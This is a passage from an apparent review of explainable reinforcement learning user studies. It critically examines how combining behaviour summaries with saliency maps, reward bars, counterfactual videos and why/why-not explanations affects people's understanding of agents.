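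*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020), the preprint of the 2021 study, describes the original procedure in full. The program simulates games and keeps a fixed number of moments, five in the first experiments. When it finds a moment more important than the least important one it holds, it replaces that one. It stores each moment as a short clip that includes the steps just before and after. The diversity variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This prevents the summary from filling up with near-identical moments, such as repeated escapes from a ghost.

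In two early experiments, with 40 and 48 participants, people were significantly better at identifying the stronger of two Pac-Man agents when they saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries than when they saw random clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested other ways of choosing moments, comparing summaries that each used one criterion with summaries that combined several. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline, including in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a study of written summaries.

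### Adding saliency maps to the summaries

In Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. Eating a power pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the character can then eat the ghosts for extra points. Huber and colleagues trained three agents. The regular agent learned from the ordinary game score, and the power pill agent received rewards only for eating power pills. The fear-ghosts agent learned from the ordinary score but lost 100 points each time a ghost caught it.

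The researchers recruited 133 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them to four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw clips of important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two saw clips drawn at random from the agent's play. Within each pair, one group also saw a saliency map laid over the game in green. The group that saw random clips without maps is the behaviour-only condition, and the group that saw important moments with maps is the combined condition. The group that saw random clips with maps stands in for a local explanation alone.

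The researchers made these saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, not by blurring or deleting parts of the picture. The method starts from the Q-value of an action and works backwards through the network, dividing the value at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels. In some layers, their version follows only the largest contributor, so the map marks a few small areas instead of most of the maze.

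Participants first watched a summary of each agent and described its strategy. They also selected the objects they thought mattered most to the agent, choosing up to three from a list of six that included power pills, ghosts and Pac-Man. They gained a point for each correct object and lost up to a point for each wrong one. Then they compared the agents in pairs and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. The researchers excluded five people from the first task and 11 from the second because they had not watched the videos properly.

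| Moments shown | Saliency maps | Object score, total for three agents | Correct choices of the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

On the object task, participants who saw important moments scored higher than those who saw ordinary ones, both without maps (p = .008) and with them (p = .00003). Huber and colleagues compared the groups using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The effect sizes imply that a random participant who saw important moments would outscore one who saw ordinary moments about 67% of the time without maps and 79% with them, counting ties as half. When participants chose the better agent, seeing important moments helped significantly without maps (p = .014) but not with them (p =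 .18).

Adding saliency maps to a good summary barely changed either score. The object score rose by 0.05 (p = .51) and correct choices by one percentage point (p = .31). These differences are too small to give any real reason to prefer the combination to the summary alone. Huber and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their results support combining local and global explanations, since the combined group scored highest.

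Among people who saw ordinary moments, saliency maps seemed to help with choosing the better agent (p = .062), but the object score was about half as high with maps (0.73) as without them (1.50). The researchers tested only whether maps improved the score (one-sided p = .965). A two-sided test would have given a p-value of roughly .07. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a saliency map on an ordinary moment can lead people to pick the wrong objects.

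The table also gives a rough estimate of the interaction, the amount by which the combined effect of two explanations differs from the sum of their separate effects. For the object score it is +0.82, because the maps lowered the score only when shown with ordinary moments. For the choice of the better agent it is −10 percentage points, because either explanation alone produced most of the gain. Based on the published confidence intervals, the standard errors are about 0.57 and 10 points, so neither interaction differs reliably from zero.

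### Why the maps added so little

The written descriptions are the best sign that maps can add something to a summary. Participants who saw important moments with maps scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.50 for those who saw important moments alone (p = .088). According to Huber and colleagues, most of the improvement came from people noticing that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Participants earned a point for this observation for each of the three agents, and they could do so just by reporting where the green patches on the maps were. The observation is still correct, though, and clips without maps do not show what the agents relied on.

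The statistical support is weak, however. The researchers ran nine tests of whether maps improved scores or satisfaction. None was significant at the .05 level, and two had p-values below .10. If the maps had no effect and the tests were independent, a little over one study in five would still have at least two p-values below .10.

Many participants apparently ignored the maps. Fewer than one in three of the reasons they gave for their answers in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the second. One participant wrote that "The green highlights didn't seem to help much". Huber and colleagues suspected that moving maps were hard to follow. Each clip showed the chosen state with the ten states before it and the ten after, about three seconds of play in total.

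People also misread the maps. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over many areas, when it had not yet learned what was important. Although the maps depended on what the network had learned, they hardly changed with the action being explained, so they could not show why the agent went left instead of right.

The way the agents differed may matter more than any of this. The researchers had given them different goals, which the saliency maps did not help people to identify. An agent whose goal is to eat power pills may rely mostly on the area around Pac-Man, just like one whose goal is to avoid ghosts. Participants in a study by Towers and colleagues could not identify goals from saliency maps either. Towers and colleagues argue that such maps work only if the network relies on the features that people expect to matter for a given goal. Huber and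 colleagues suggest that testing the maps with agents that differ in some other way might be fairer.

Nineteen participants had taken a course in AI or done research in it. Among them, those who saw important moments with maps made 2.5 correct choices out of three on average in the second task, compared with 1.6 for those who saw important moments alone. This would be expected if maps help people who know how to read them. But each group included only four or five of these participants, and the researchers had not planned the comparison, so this is weak evidence.

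Satisfaction with the explanations also depended on which summary people saw. In the first task, people who saw important moments rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.63 out of 5 without maps and 3.52 with them, while those who saw ordinary moments averaged 3.17 and 3.12. Summaries of important moments scored significantly higher both with and without maps, and the maps had no significant effect. Confidence hardly differed between the groups, though people who saw important moments without maps were slightly more confident about their analysis of the agents. This group also gave the most answers without a proper justification.

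### Reward bars in place of saliency maps

Septon and colleagues expected people to find reward bars easier to interpret than saliency maps. They ran two experiments, one with a driving agent and one with a Pac-Man agent. Each experiment had four groups, which saw either ordinary or important moments, with or without reward bars. After excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants in the driving experiment and 159 in the Pac-Man experiment.

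The driving experiment used four agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. Participants saw eight moments for each agent. The Pac-Man experiment used three agents, which mainly sought normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts, and participants saw five moments for each. Each preference question had three possible answers, so guessing would give a score of about 33%.

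| Comparison of preference scores | Driving | Pac-Man |
|---|---|---|
| Bars added to ordinary moments | Higher with bars (p = .014) | Higher with bars (p < .001) |
| Bars added to important moments | Higher with bars (p = .018) | Higher with bars (p < .001) |
| Important instead of ordinary moments, no bars | No significant difference | Higher with important moments (p = .002) |
| Important instead of ordinary moments, with bars | No significant difference | No significant difference |

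Reward bars therefore helped people who already had a summary, but a better choice of moments did not significantly help people who already had reward bars, the stronger of the two explanations.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the preference question too well. One participant explained that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills", and anyone who can read the answer off a chart has little use for carefully chosen moments. (They also suspect that the summaries did little for the driving agents because there are only so many ways to behave on a motorway.)

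In Pac-Man, the answer key also favoured the bars. The rewards alone did not determine what each agent preferred. The maze contains far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts, so an agent could care most about normal pills even though each one was worth little. The researchers therefore decided on the correct answers by observing each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games. The bars plot those same Q-values, so participants who saw them had part of the evidence behind the answer key. This makes the bars' advantage in Pac-Man less impressive than the p-values suggest, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

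### The exceptions

The combination did not give the best results overall, but Septon and colleagues point to two agents for which it seemed to help. Both agents only slightly preferred one goal over another. The driving agent "Fast and Furious" received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The blue ghost agent in Pac-Man had similar Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills. The table gives the share of correct answers to these comparisons.

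| Group | "Fast and Furious" | Blue ghost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moments | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Important moments | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary moments and bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important moments and bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

For "Fast and Furious", the combined group was 0.11 ahead of the group with bars and ordinary moments. The confidence intervals run from 0.41 to 0.69 for the combined group and from 0.34 to 0.54 for the other, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.28. A study would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 on a single right-or-wrong question, and this one had about 32.

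The researchers also picked out these cases after finding no overall advantage. With seven agents and several questions about each, the combined group was bound to do better on some questions by chance. It makes sense that a second explanation would help when the first leaves the answer unclear, and a new experiment could test this by choosing such cases in advance.

For the blue ghost agent, adding the bars to the summary made almost no difference, even taking the scores at face value. The combined group scored 0.31 and the group with important moments alone scored 0.30. All four groups scored below the 0.33 expected from guessing.

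### Still images and videos

In Septon and colleagues' study, participants without reward bars watched video clips, while those with bars saw a single still image from the middle of each clip, so the groups differed in more than the bars. Bars are hard to show alongside video because they take time to read and change with every state. The earlier trouble with saliency maps on video had also encouraged the researchers to use stills.

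Adding the bars therefore meant removing the motion, and the experiment measured the combined effect of both changes. If the videos were useful, losing them hid some of the bars' benefit. If a still image is easier to study than a clip, some of the bars' apparent benefit came from the format. The experiment had no group that saw stills without bars, which would have separated these effects.

The complication matters even more for the combination. In Pac-Man, one participant who saw a video summary inferred the power pill agent's preference from the way it would "go for a power pill, eat it and turn around". A still image can't show that. The combined group saw the right moments but not what the agent did before and after them, and this context is a large part of what a behaviour summary offers. The experiment shows that a better choice of stills added little to the bars. It leaves open whether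 a full video summary would have added more, because nobody saw both. (Amitai and colleagues later paired reward bars with videos, though the clips were of actions the agent had not taken.)

Judging by their ratings, participants did not seem to notice how much the bars helped them. For the driving agents, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between the groups. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 4.93 with ordinary moments alone and between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three groups. The combined group was about as satisfied as the group with only a summary, despite being much more accurate.

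### Later studies

Other local explanations may add more to a summary than saliency maps do. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) took Pac-Man moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and added altered pictures of the game in which the agent would have acted differently. For example, if the agent takes a detour to a pill, an altered picture might show that it would go straight there if a nearby ghost were missing. This suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost rather than overlooking the shorter path. Participants in their user study analysed the agents' strategies best when they saw pictures made by their new method.

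*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) directly compared a local explanation, a global explanation and a combination of the two. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes interfered with its actions. The local explanation gave two Q-values at particular moments, one for the task and one for the risk of a collision. The global explanation was a graph that grouped similar situations and showed the agent's actions as arrows. The combination added the two Q-values to the graph and, where a separate safety policy was in use, marked the actions that policy had chosen. The 270 participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

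| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues took these results to confirm that the combination was better than either part. For the unprotected agents, it did no better than the graph alone. For the protected ones, it beat the graph by 3.7 points, but the paper reports no significance test. Each method was shown to 90 people, who answered three questions each. Of the 270 answers per method, 209 were right with the combination and 199 with the graph alone. Even if every answer were independent, a gap of ten or more would arise by chance about one time in three.

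The lead also came entirely from one of the three protected agents. The paper's breakdown gives the global group 40.2% for this agent, but the figure would have to be about 67.8% to match the group's overall average of 73.7%. With the corrected figure, the combination was 11 points ahead for that agent, one point ahead for another and one point behind for the third. When participants had to say which of two agents was safer, an average of 81% chose correctly with the combination and 84% with the graph alone.

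*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) also offered users a global and a local explanation, in this case of agents in a small strategy game. The global explanation was a graph of causes and effects across many games, with, for example, an arrow from the number of barracks to the number of soldiers. The local explanation showed how strong such links were at a particular moment. Eight experienced players of strategy games first compared the global graph with their own ideas about a game they had watched, then predicted what would happen next in several situations. They got all eight predictions right with the local explanation. Without it, they got four out of eight right, although they could look back at earlier moments and see scores for how much each feature had contributed.

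Everyone had already seen the global graph, so this experiment compared two local explanations on top of the same global one, not two explanations with one. As in the study by Septon and colleagues, participants who gained one source of information lost another, because those with the local causal explanation could not look back. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as exploratory, and with 16 independent answers, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. One expert also struggled with a pair of arrows that showed two types of soldier each reducing the number of the other. The expert needed the experimenter's help to see that this was a trade-off in what to produce and not a contradiction.

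## Combining reward bars with videos of the action not taken

Amitai and colleagues asked participants to work out which goals a simulated car prioritised, as in the driving experiment by Septon and colleagues. People who only watched selected moments of the car's behaviour scored lowest. Those who also received either reward bars or counterfactual outcome videos scored somewhat higher, and those who received both scored highest by a clear margin. A second study, in which each person saw all the explanations, produced almost the same scores.

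### How COViz makes the videos

Amitai and colleagues call their method COViz, short for Counterfactual Outcome Visualization. It needs a simulator that can save a situation and return to it.

1. The agent drives in the simulator. In each situation, the program notes the action with the highest Q-value and the action with the second-highest.
2. The program forces the agent to take the second-best action, then lets it carry on under its own policy. It records this alternative path for seven steps.
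3. The program restores the saved situation, and the agent takes the action it preferred.
4. At the end of the drive, the program pairs each alternative path with the path the agent really followed from the same situation.

The viewer sees both paths in one clip, with a red rectangle showing where the agent's car would have been. The rectangle starts around the car and moves away from it as the paths diverge.

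The program forces only one action, so the clip shows how the agent would have recovered from a single departure from its plan, not how a car with different goals would drive. Amitai and colleagues used the second-best action because they assumed it was the most likely alternative, but the program can also use the worst action or one the user picks. They chose a length of seven steps because a shorter clip would not give the paths time to separate, and a longer one would include events that had little to do with the decision.

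Two hundred simulated drives per agent produce far more pairs than anyone could watch, so the program ranks them. The importance of a situation s is

I(s) = |V(s_chosen) − V(s_other)|

Here s_chosen and s_other are the situations at the ends of the two paths, and V is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from a situation. If the agent expects to earn 40 points after the end of its own path and 31 after the end of the other, the importance is 9. Participants saw the four highest-ranked pairs for each agent, and the program skipped any pair that overlapped too much with one it had already chosen.

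The researchers had also tried ranking moments by the gap in Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. But this picked moments when the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that it did so straight after the forced action, so the two paths looked almost identical. Comparing the ends of the paths avoids this problem, but any reward the car earns during the seven steps has no effect on the ranking, because V counts only future reward. If the car changes lane twice and ends up where it would have been anyway, the importance is zero, even for an agent that gets most of its reward from changing lanes.

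### The first study

The three cars had the same rewards as three of the four driving agents that Septon and colleagues used. One received 8 points for driving in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for high speed. The other two were the cars described earlier, one of which received the most points for changing lanes and the other for high speed.

Amitai and colleagues recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to four groups. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished unusually fast, which left 115. Each person studied all three cars with the same type of explanation and compared each car's three goals in pairs, making nine comparisons in total. Participants could go back to the explanations while answering.

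| Group | Condition | Participants | Mean preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | Behaviour-only | 27 | 0.31 |
| Counterfactual videos | Single-explanation | 30 | 0.42 |
| Reward bars | Single-explanation | 31 | 0.45 |
| Videos and bars | Combined | 27 | 0.64 |

(All four groups saw the same moments for a given car, so even the first group had the benefit of a selection.)

Participants answered about three of nine questions correctly with summaries only, four with either explanation, and nearly six with both. The combined group scored significantly higher than the videos group (p < .001), the bars group (p < .001) and the summaries-only group (p = .002). The last p-value looks like a misprint, because the test statistic printed beside it implies a value well below .001. The test statistics also suggest that a random member of the combined group would outscore a random member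 of the bars group about 76% of the time, counting ties as half.

Anderson and colleagues did not report these direct tests for their description scores. The combined group scored 0.19 higher than the better single-explanation group. The test statistics suggest that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.2, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.30 for the difference. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

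There is less evidence that the two explanations reinforced each other. Compared with summaries only, the videos added 0.11 and the bars 0.14, so both together would add 0.25 if the effects were additive. They added 0.33. The interaction is therefore +0.08, with a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be zero.

Amitai and colleagues report that the combination helped most with the first car. They call this car tricky because its second preference, being in the right-most lane, goes along with its first, changing lanes. But in their table of rewards, that description fits the third car, and the first car preferred the right-most lane, so it is unclear which car they meant.

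### Was one explanation better than none?

Amitai and colleagues conclude that their videos are beneficial by themselves, but they report no test comparing either the videos or the bars with summaries only. With groups of this size and a standard deviation of 0.2, a difference would have to be about 0.11 to be statistically significant. The difference would probably be significant for the bars and borderline for the videos.

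They also do not state what score guessing would produce. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), a shorter account of the same research, mentions that participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent between the two goals, so guessing gives a score of about 0.33. The summaries-only group, at 0.31, did no better than guessing.

Yet none of the three cars was indifferent between any two goals. Someone who never chose "indifferent" and guessed at random between the other two answers would have averaged 0.50. People with a single explanation did badly by this standard, and only the combined group averaged above 0.50.

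The shorter account also describes the first study as having 90 participants in three groups, with no summaries-only group. In the full paper, the three groups with explanations total 88 people. The researchers may therefore have recruited the summaries-only group later. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to it, and any comparison with it is less reliable. The comparison of two explanations with one would not be affected.

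### The second study and the problem of order

In the second study, 49 people each saw all three types of explanation, one for each car. There was no summaries-only condition. This design lets people compare the explanations, and it removes differences between groups as a source of error. Participants scored 0.40 with videos, 0.48 with bars and 0.63 with both. They again did significantly better with the combination than with either alone (p < .001 for both), and the difference between videos and bars was again not significant (p = .064).

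The videos and the bars were shown in random order, but the combination always came last because the researchers thought it more natural to show it after its two parts. By then, participants had answered the same questions about two other cars and had learned to read each explanation separately. Some of the gain could come from this practice, though tiredness could also have reduced it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) names practice and tiredness as effects that a study has to account for when the same person sees several types of explanation.

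Researchers can often deal with order by including it in the statistical analysis. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, people taught a robot in three modes, and the analysis estimated the effect of the mode separately from the effect of its position in the sequence. This works only if each mode appears in more than one position. In the study by Amitai and colleagues, all the combined scores, and only those, came from the third position, so no analysis of the scores can separate the effect of combining explanations from the effect of position.

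This objection doesn't apply to the first study. Each person got the same type of explanation for all three cars, which appeared in random order. The combined group may have improved with practice, but the other groups had the same amount of practice.

The two studies together also suggest that practice mattered little. Participants in the second study had already studied two cars when they reached the combination. Those in the first study had studied one on average, since the score covers their first, second and third cars. A large effect of practice should have made the score for the combination noticeably higher in the second study, but it was 0.63 there and 0.64 in the first.

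A smaller problem is that Amitai and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test in both studies. The test assumes that scores come from different people, but in the second study each person had a score in all three conditions. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) used paired tests for a similar design. The mistake probably did no harm. If people who do well with one explanation tend to do well with another, ignoring the pairing makes a real difference harder to detect.

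### Moments the agent often encounters

Amitai and colleagues repeated their main study with moments drawn at random from the agent's driving, so that they showed its typical behaviour. They report the scores in a supplement and summarise the results in a few sentences. When the moments were informative, all the explanations were useful and did not differ significantly. When the moments were less informative, either explanation alone was less useful than random guessing, and only the combination was more useful than guessing.

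This result is more limited than the main study's. It supports giving people both explanations when one leaves the answer unclear, which is also when Septon and colleagues thought their combination had helped. It does not support adding a second explanation when the first is already clear. It is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the main study, where the program had selected moments for their importance and the combination still did clearly better. The summary does not define "informative", and a moment in which the two paths end far apart may not reveal what the agent values.

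### Bars for one action or for two

The groups also differed in how many reward bars they saw. According to the caption of the figure illustrating the explanations, people given bars alone saw them for the action the agent had chosen, while those given the combination also saw bars for the alternative. The paper's instructions for combining the methods also specify both sets of bars.

Other passages in the paper describe reward bars as covering alternative actions, but those passages are about the method in general. Amitai and colleagues say they chose it for comparison because it illustrates trade-offs between actions, which a chart of one action cannot do. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues introduced the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* to explain, in terms of types of reward, why an agent prefers one action to another. So if the caption is right, the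 bars group received a reduced version of the method.

An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a car gets 8 points each time it changes lane, 5 for each step it spends in the right-most lane and 1 for each step at high speed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume its estimates cover only the next seven steps and are exactly right.

| Action | From changing lanes | From the right-most lane | From speed | Total Q-value |
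|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane (chosen) | 16 | 20 | 2 | 38 |
| Stay (second-best) | 8 | 25 | 2 | 35 |

The right-lane bar is taller than the lane-change bar (20 versus 16) only because the car spends four steps in the right-most lane and changes lanes twice. A participant who sees only the first row will probably answer, wrongly, that the car values the right-most lane more than changing lanes.

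The video could correct this mistake. Someone who sees two lane changes and four steps in the right-most lane can work out that each change is worth 8 points and each step 5. Here the explanations really do complement each other. (Real bars cover much more of the future than a seven-step clip, so real participants could do this only roughly.)

But the second row could correct the mistake without any video. It shows that the car gives up 5 points from the right-most lane to gain 8 from changing lanes now. A participant who compares the rows can see which goal determined the car's choice.

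The combined group had both the video and the second row of bars, and the bars group had neither. The combined group's lead of 0.19 might therefore come from the video, the extra bars or the two together. This problem applies to both studies by Amitai and colleagues, and random assignment does not solve it. The experiment by Anderson and colleagues has a similar problem, because its combined group could look at more rows of saliency maps than the group with maps alone.

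Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the combined group received more information. They argue that more information does not necessarily improve results, as Anderson and colleagues had found, and infer that the two methods must supply complementary information. The premise is true, but the second set of bars could still have been the information people needed.

Contrastive explanations explain a choice by comparing it with an alternative. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, ran an experiment with 628 people who received advice from an AI system. Explanations that compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made improved people's own decision-making more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. It is therefore plausible that adding the alternative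 to a chart would help, but research on contrastive explanations does not settle the question.

Narayanan and colleagues found no such benefit for agents. They explained a maze agent's policy with a decision tree, a branching diagram that leads from features of the situation to an action. The complete version always showed the action. The contrastive version showed it only where the agent departed from a simple policy that participants had memorised, and otherwise indicated that the agent followed that policy. People generally did better with the complete version when it was no larger than the contrastive one, and no worse when it was larger. This result is not strong evidence against a second set of bars either, because the contrastive tree made people fill in actions from memory, whereas the extra bars add information to the screen.

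The comparison with the videos group is sounder, because both groups saw the same videos and only the combined group saw any bars. Adding a full reward-bar explanation to the videos raised the score from 0.42 to 0.64, which is good evidence that two kinds of explanation can be better than one. The result does not show that the pair is better than the best single explanation, because bars for both actions might have done as well alone.

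To settle this, a study would need a group that saw bars for both actions but no counterfactual video. The closest existing evidence is Septon and colleagues' driving experiment, in which participants saw bars for all five available actions next to a still image. Their scores for the car that preferred speed were below 0.64 even when the moments shown were well chosen, but one difficult judgment is weak evidence of how people would do with all three cars.

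### What participants thought of the combination

At the end of the second study, participants ranked the three types of explanation. Twenty-eight of the 49 (57%) ranked the videos first and 26 (53%) ranked the combination last, even though participants scored lowest with the videos and highest with the combination. One participant wrote that "the combination is too confusing for me". A few disagreed, including one who found the separate explanations much more confusing.

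Satisfaction, rated from 1 to 7, and confidence, rated from 1 to 5, hardly differed between the conditions, and none of the differences was significant.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 2 | Confidence, study 1 | Confidence, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 5.40 | – | – | – |
| Counterfactual videos | 4.90 | 5.16 | 4.04 | 3.93 |
| Reward bars | 5.06 | 5.06 | 3.80 | 4.02 |
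| Videos and bars | 5.29 | 5.04 | 4.03 | 3.83 |

The people who saw only summaries gave the highest average satisfaction rating, but scored no better than they would have by guessing. They had nothing to compare their summaries with, and may not have realized how little they had learned.

Amitai and colleagues suspect that the combination ranked last because it overloaded people. Earlier in the paper, however, they interpret its high scores as a sign that it did not demand too much mental effort. Both could be true, since people can succeed at something they find tiring, but the researchers report no measurements of workload that would settle this. The fixed order may also have lowered the combination's rank, even if it raised its score, because people saw the combination at the end of the survey, when they were most likely to be tired. To avoid overloading users, the researchers suggest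 revealing the information in stages and letting users control how much they see at once.

In the study by Towers and colleagues, too, participants' ratings did not reliably reflect their accuracy. They rated their understanding of a video explanation at 3.56 out of 5 and of a written description of the agent's next action at 3.50, although they identified the agent's goal nearly twice as often with the video. Confidence was somewhat related to accuracy with the video, where very confident answers were right 60% of the time. With the written description, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer who chose between explanations by asking users which they liked, or how sure they felt, could easily discard the one that most improved their understanding of the agent.

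## Studies of "why" and "why not" questions

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided what to explain, and everyone in a group saw the same kinds of bars, maps or videos. An explanation can also answer a question that a user has about the agent. Researchers commonly distinguish five types of question:

- What: what did the system do, or what is happening now?
- Why: why did it do that?
- Why not: why didn't it do something else?
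- What if: what would it do if the situation were different?
- How to: what would have to be true for it to do a particular thing?

(Counterfactual outcome videos answer a variant of the what-if question, about a different action instead of a different situation.)

Answers to "why" and "why not" questions often contain much of the same information, because a "why" question usually contains an implicit "why not" question.

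### The hidden half of a why question

"Why P?" usually means "why P rather than Q?", where Q is an alternative called the foil. The answer depends on the foil, which people seldom state. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

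Besch and Gerstenberg studied how listeners work out the foil of a "why" question, meaning the alternative the asker has in mind. They had 200 people read 15 short stories, including one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group chose the foil for questions such as "Why did Sally open the window?", where the asker might be wondering why she had not turned on the air conditioning. Three other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The three judgements also correlated strongly with one another, so the experiment only partly separates them.

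A system that answers why questions also has to guess the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. Four language models, none among today's strongest, matched people's most common choice of foil in 5 to 12 of the 15 stories.

A correct explanation can be unsatisfying if it wrongly guesses which alternative the user has in mind. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, compared explanations of a robot that made pancakes. One short explanation addressed why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to be flipped. People preferred a longer explanation that included this fact. Winikoff suggests that they may not have considered tossing a likely action.

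### Five answers from one decision tree

The best-known experiment on question types is by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. They recruited 211 people online to learn how a rule-based system turned its inputs into a decision. Participants studied 24 examples and then took tests without explanations.

One of the paper's examples is a system that judges from sensor readings whether someone is exercising. Here is a small decision tree of that kind, with invented thresholds:

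1. Is the person's pace above 5 km/h? If not, the output is "not exercising".
2. If it is, is the heart rate above 110? If so, the output is "exercising". Otherwise it is "not exercising".

Suppose the pace is 3 km/h and the heart rate is 90. The tree supplies an answer to each type of question:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the system decide? | Not exercising |
| Why? | The pace is not above 5 km/h |
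| Why not "exercising"? | The pace is not above 5 km/h, and the heart rate is not above 110 |
| How could the output be "exercising"? | With a pace above 5 km/h and a heart rate above 110 |
| What if the heart rate were 130? | Still not exercising |

The why answer gives the conditions on the branch the system followed. The why-not answer gives the conditions the person failed to meet on the other branch. Both mention pace, but in this case only the why-not answer shows that heart rate matters too.

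The advantage shrinks as users see more examples. When someone runs and the system outputs "exercising", the why answer is that their pace is above 5 km/h and their heart rate is above 110. A user who sees why answers for every branch has seen all the rules in the tree. Why-not answers might help them see them all sooner, but contain no further rules. The system also has only two outputs, so each has only one alternative, and "why not exercising?" means the same as "why did it say 'not exercising'?"

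Lim and colleagues found that people who received "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. People who received "why not" explanations understood it less well than the "why" group but still performed adequately. "How to" and "what if" explanations helped less. Perhaps "why not" explanations are harder to learn from because the reader must work out the rule from a list of failed conditions.

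The experiment had one behaviour-only condition and four conditions with a single type of explanation each, so no group received two types. The results support giving people a why answer, but they can't show whether people should also get a why-not answer. The experiment also used a system that makes one decision at a time from its current inputs. An agent that plays a game or drives on a road has to consider what its action will lead to, so there is more for a second answer to explain.

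### How much the answers overlap for agents

In Winikoff's system, the answer to "why X rather than F?" is always part of the answer to "why X?". The system explains BDI agents, whose programs choose actions using stored beliefs, desires and intentions. One such agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting free coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

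- Its goal is to get coffee from the kitchen.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, is out.
- It ranks its own card above a colleague's.
- It ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from the shop.

If the question is "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two parts remain: the agent has its own card, and it ranks that card above a colleague's. Winikoff treats the foil as a filter. If E(X) is the set of reasons for action X, and E(X/F) the set of reasons for choosing X over F, then

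E(X/F) ⊆ E(X)

Adding the short, contrastive answer to the full one gives a person no new reasons, but it could still help by pointing out which of the six reasons decided between the cards. This matters more for complicated agents. In 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, once the full answer had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant as the full answer grew.

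Winikoff also ran an experiment with 104 participants who received no explanation, full explanations or contrastive ones. The experiment measured trust and self-rated understanding rather than accuracy. It had no combined condition, because participants saw both kinds of explanation only after giving their ratings, when they were asked which they preferred. People with contrastive explanations rated their understanding higher than people with full ones in one of six scenarios (p = .041). If the type of explanation made no difference and the six tests were independent, at least one would be significant about a quarter of the time. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with no explanation.

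The two kinds of explanation can overlap less. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) presents explanations for a system that watches someone play and infers their goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes to storage locations. For each move, the program calculates how strongly it counts for or against a possible goal. The answer to "why this goal?" is the move that counts most strongly for it, and the answer to "why not that one?" is the move that counts most strongly against it.

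In one example, the player could push both boxes to the predicted goal only from the right, and to the other goals only from the left. The "why" answer was the eighth and latest move, which put the player to the right of the boxes. The "why not" answer was the second move, which led away from the other goals. A person who got only one answer would miss the evidence in the other. Yet the human annotators gave the second move as an answer to both questions.

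Alshehri and colleagues had also asked 36 people to explain their own guesses about a player's goal. A third answered why questions, a third why-not questions and a third both. The people who answered both distinguished more clearly between the two kinds of answer. So the overlap depends partly on how the answers are produced. A system that generates the two answers separately may repeat itself, but it can divide the material between them if it plans them together.

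### What people ask when they can ask anything

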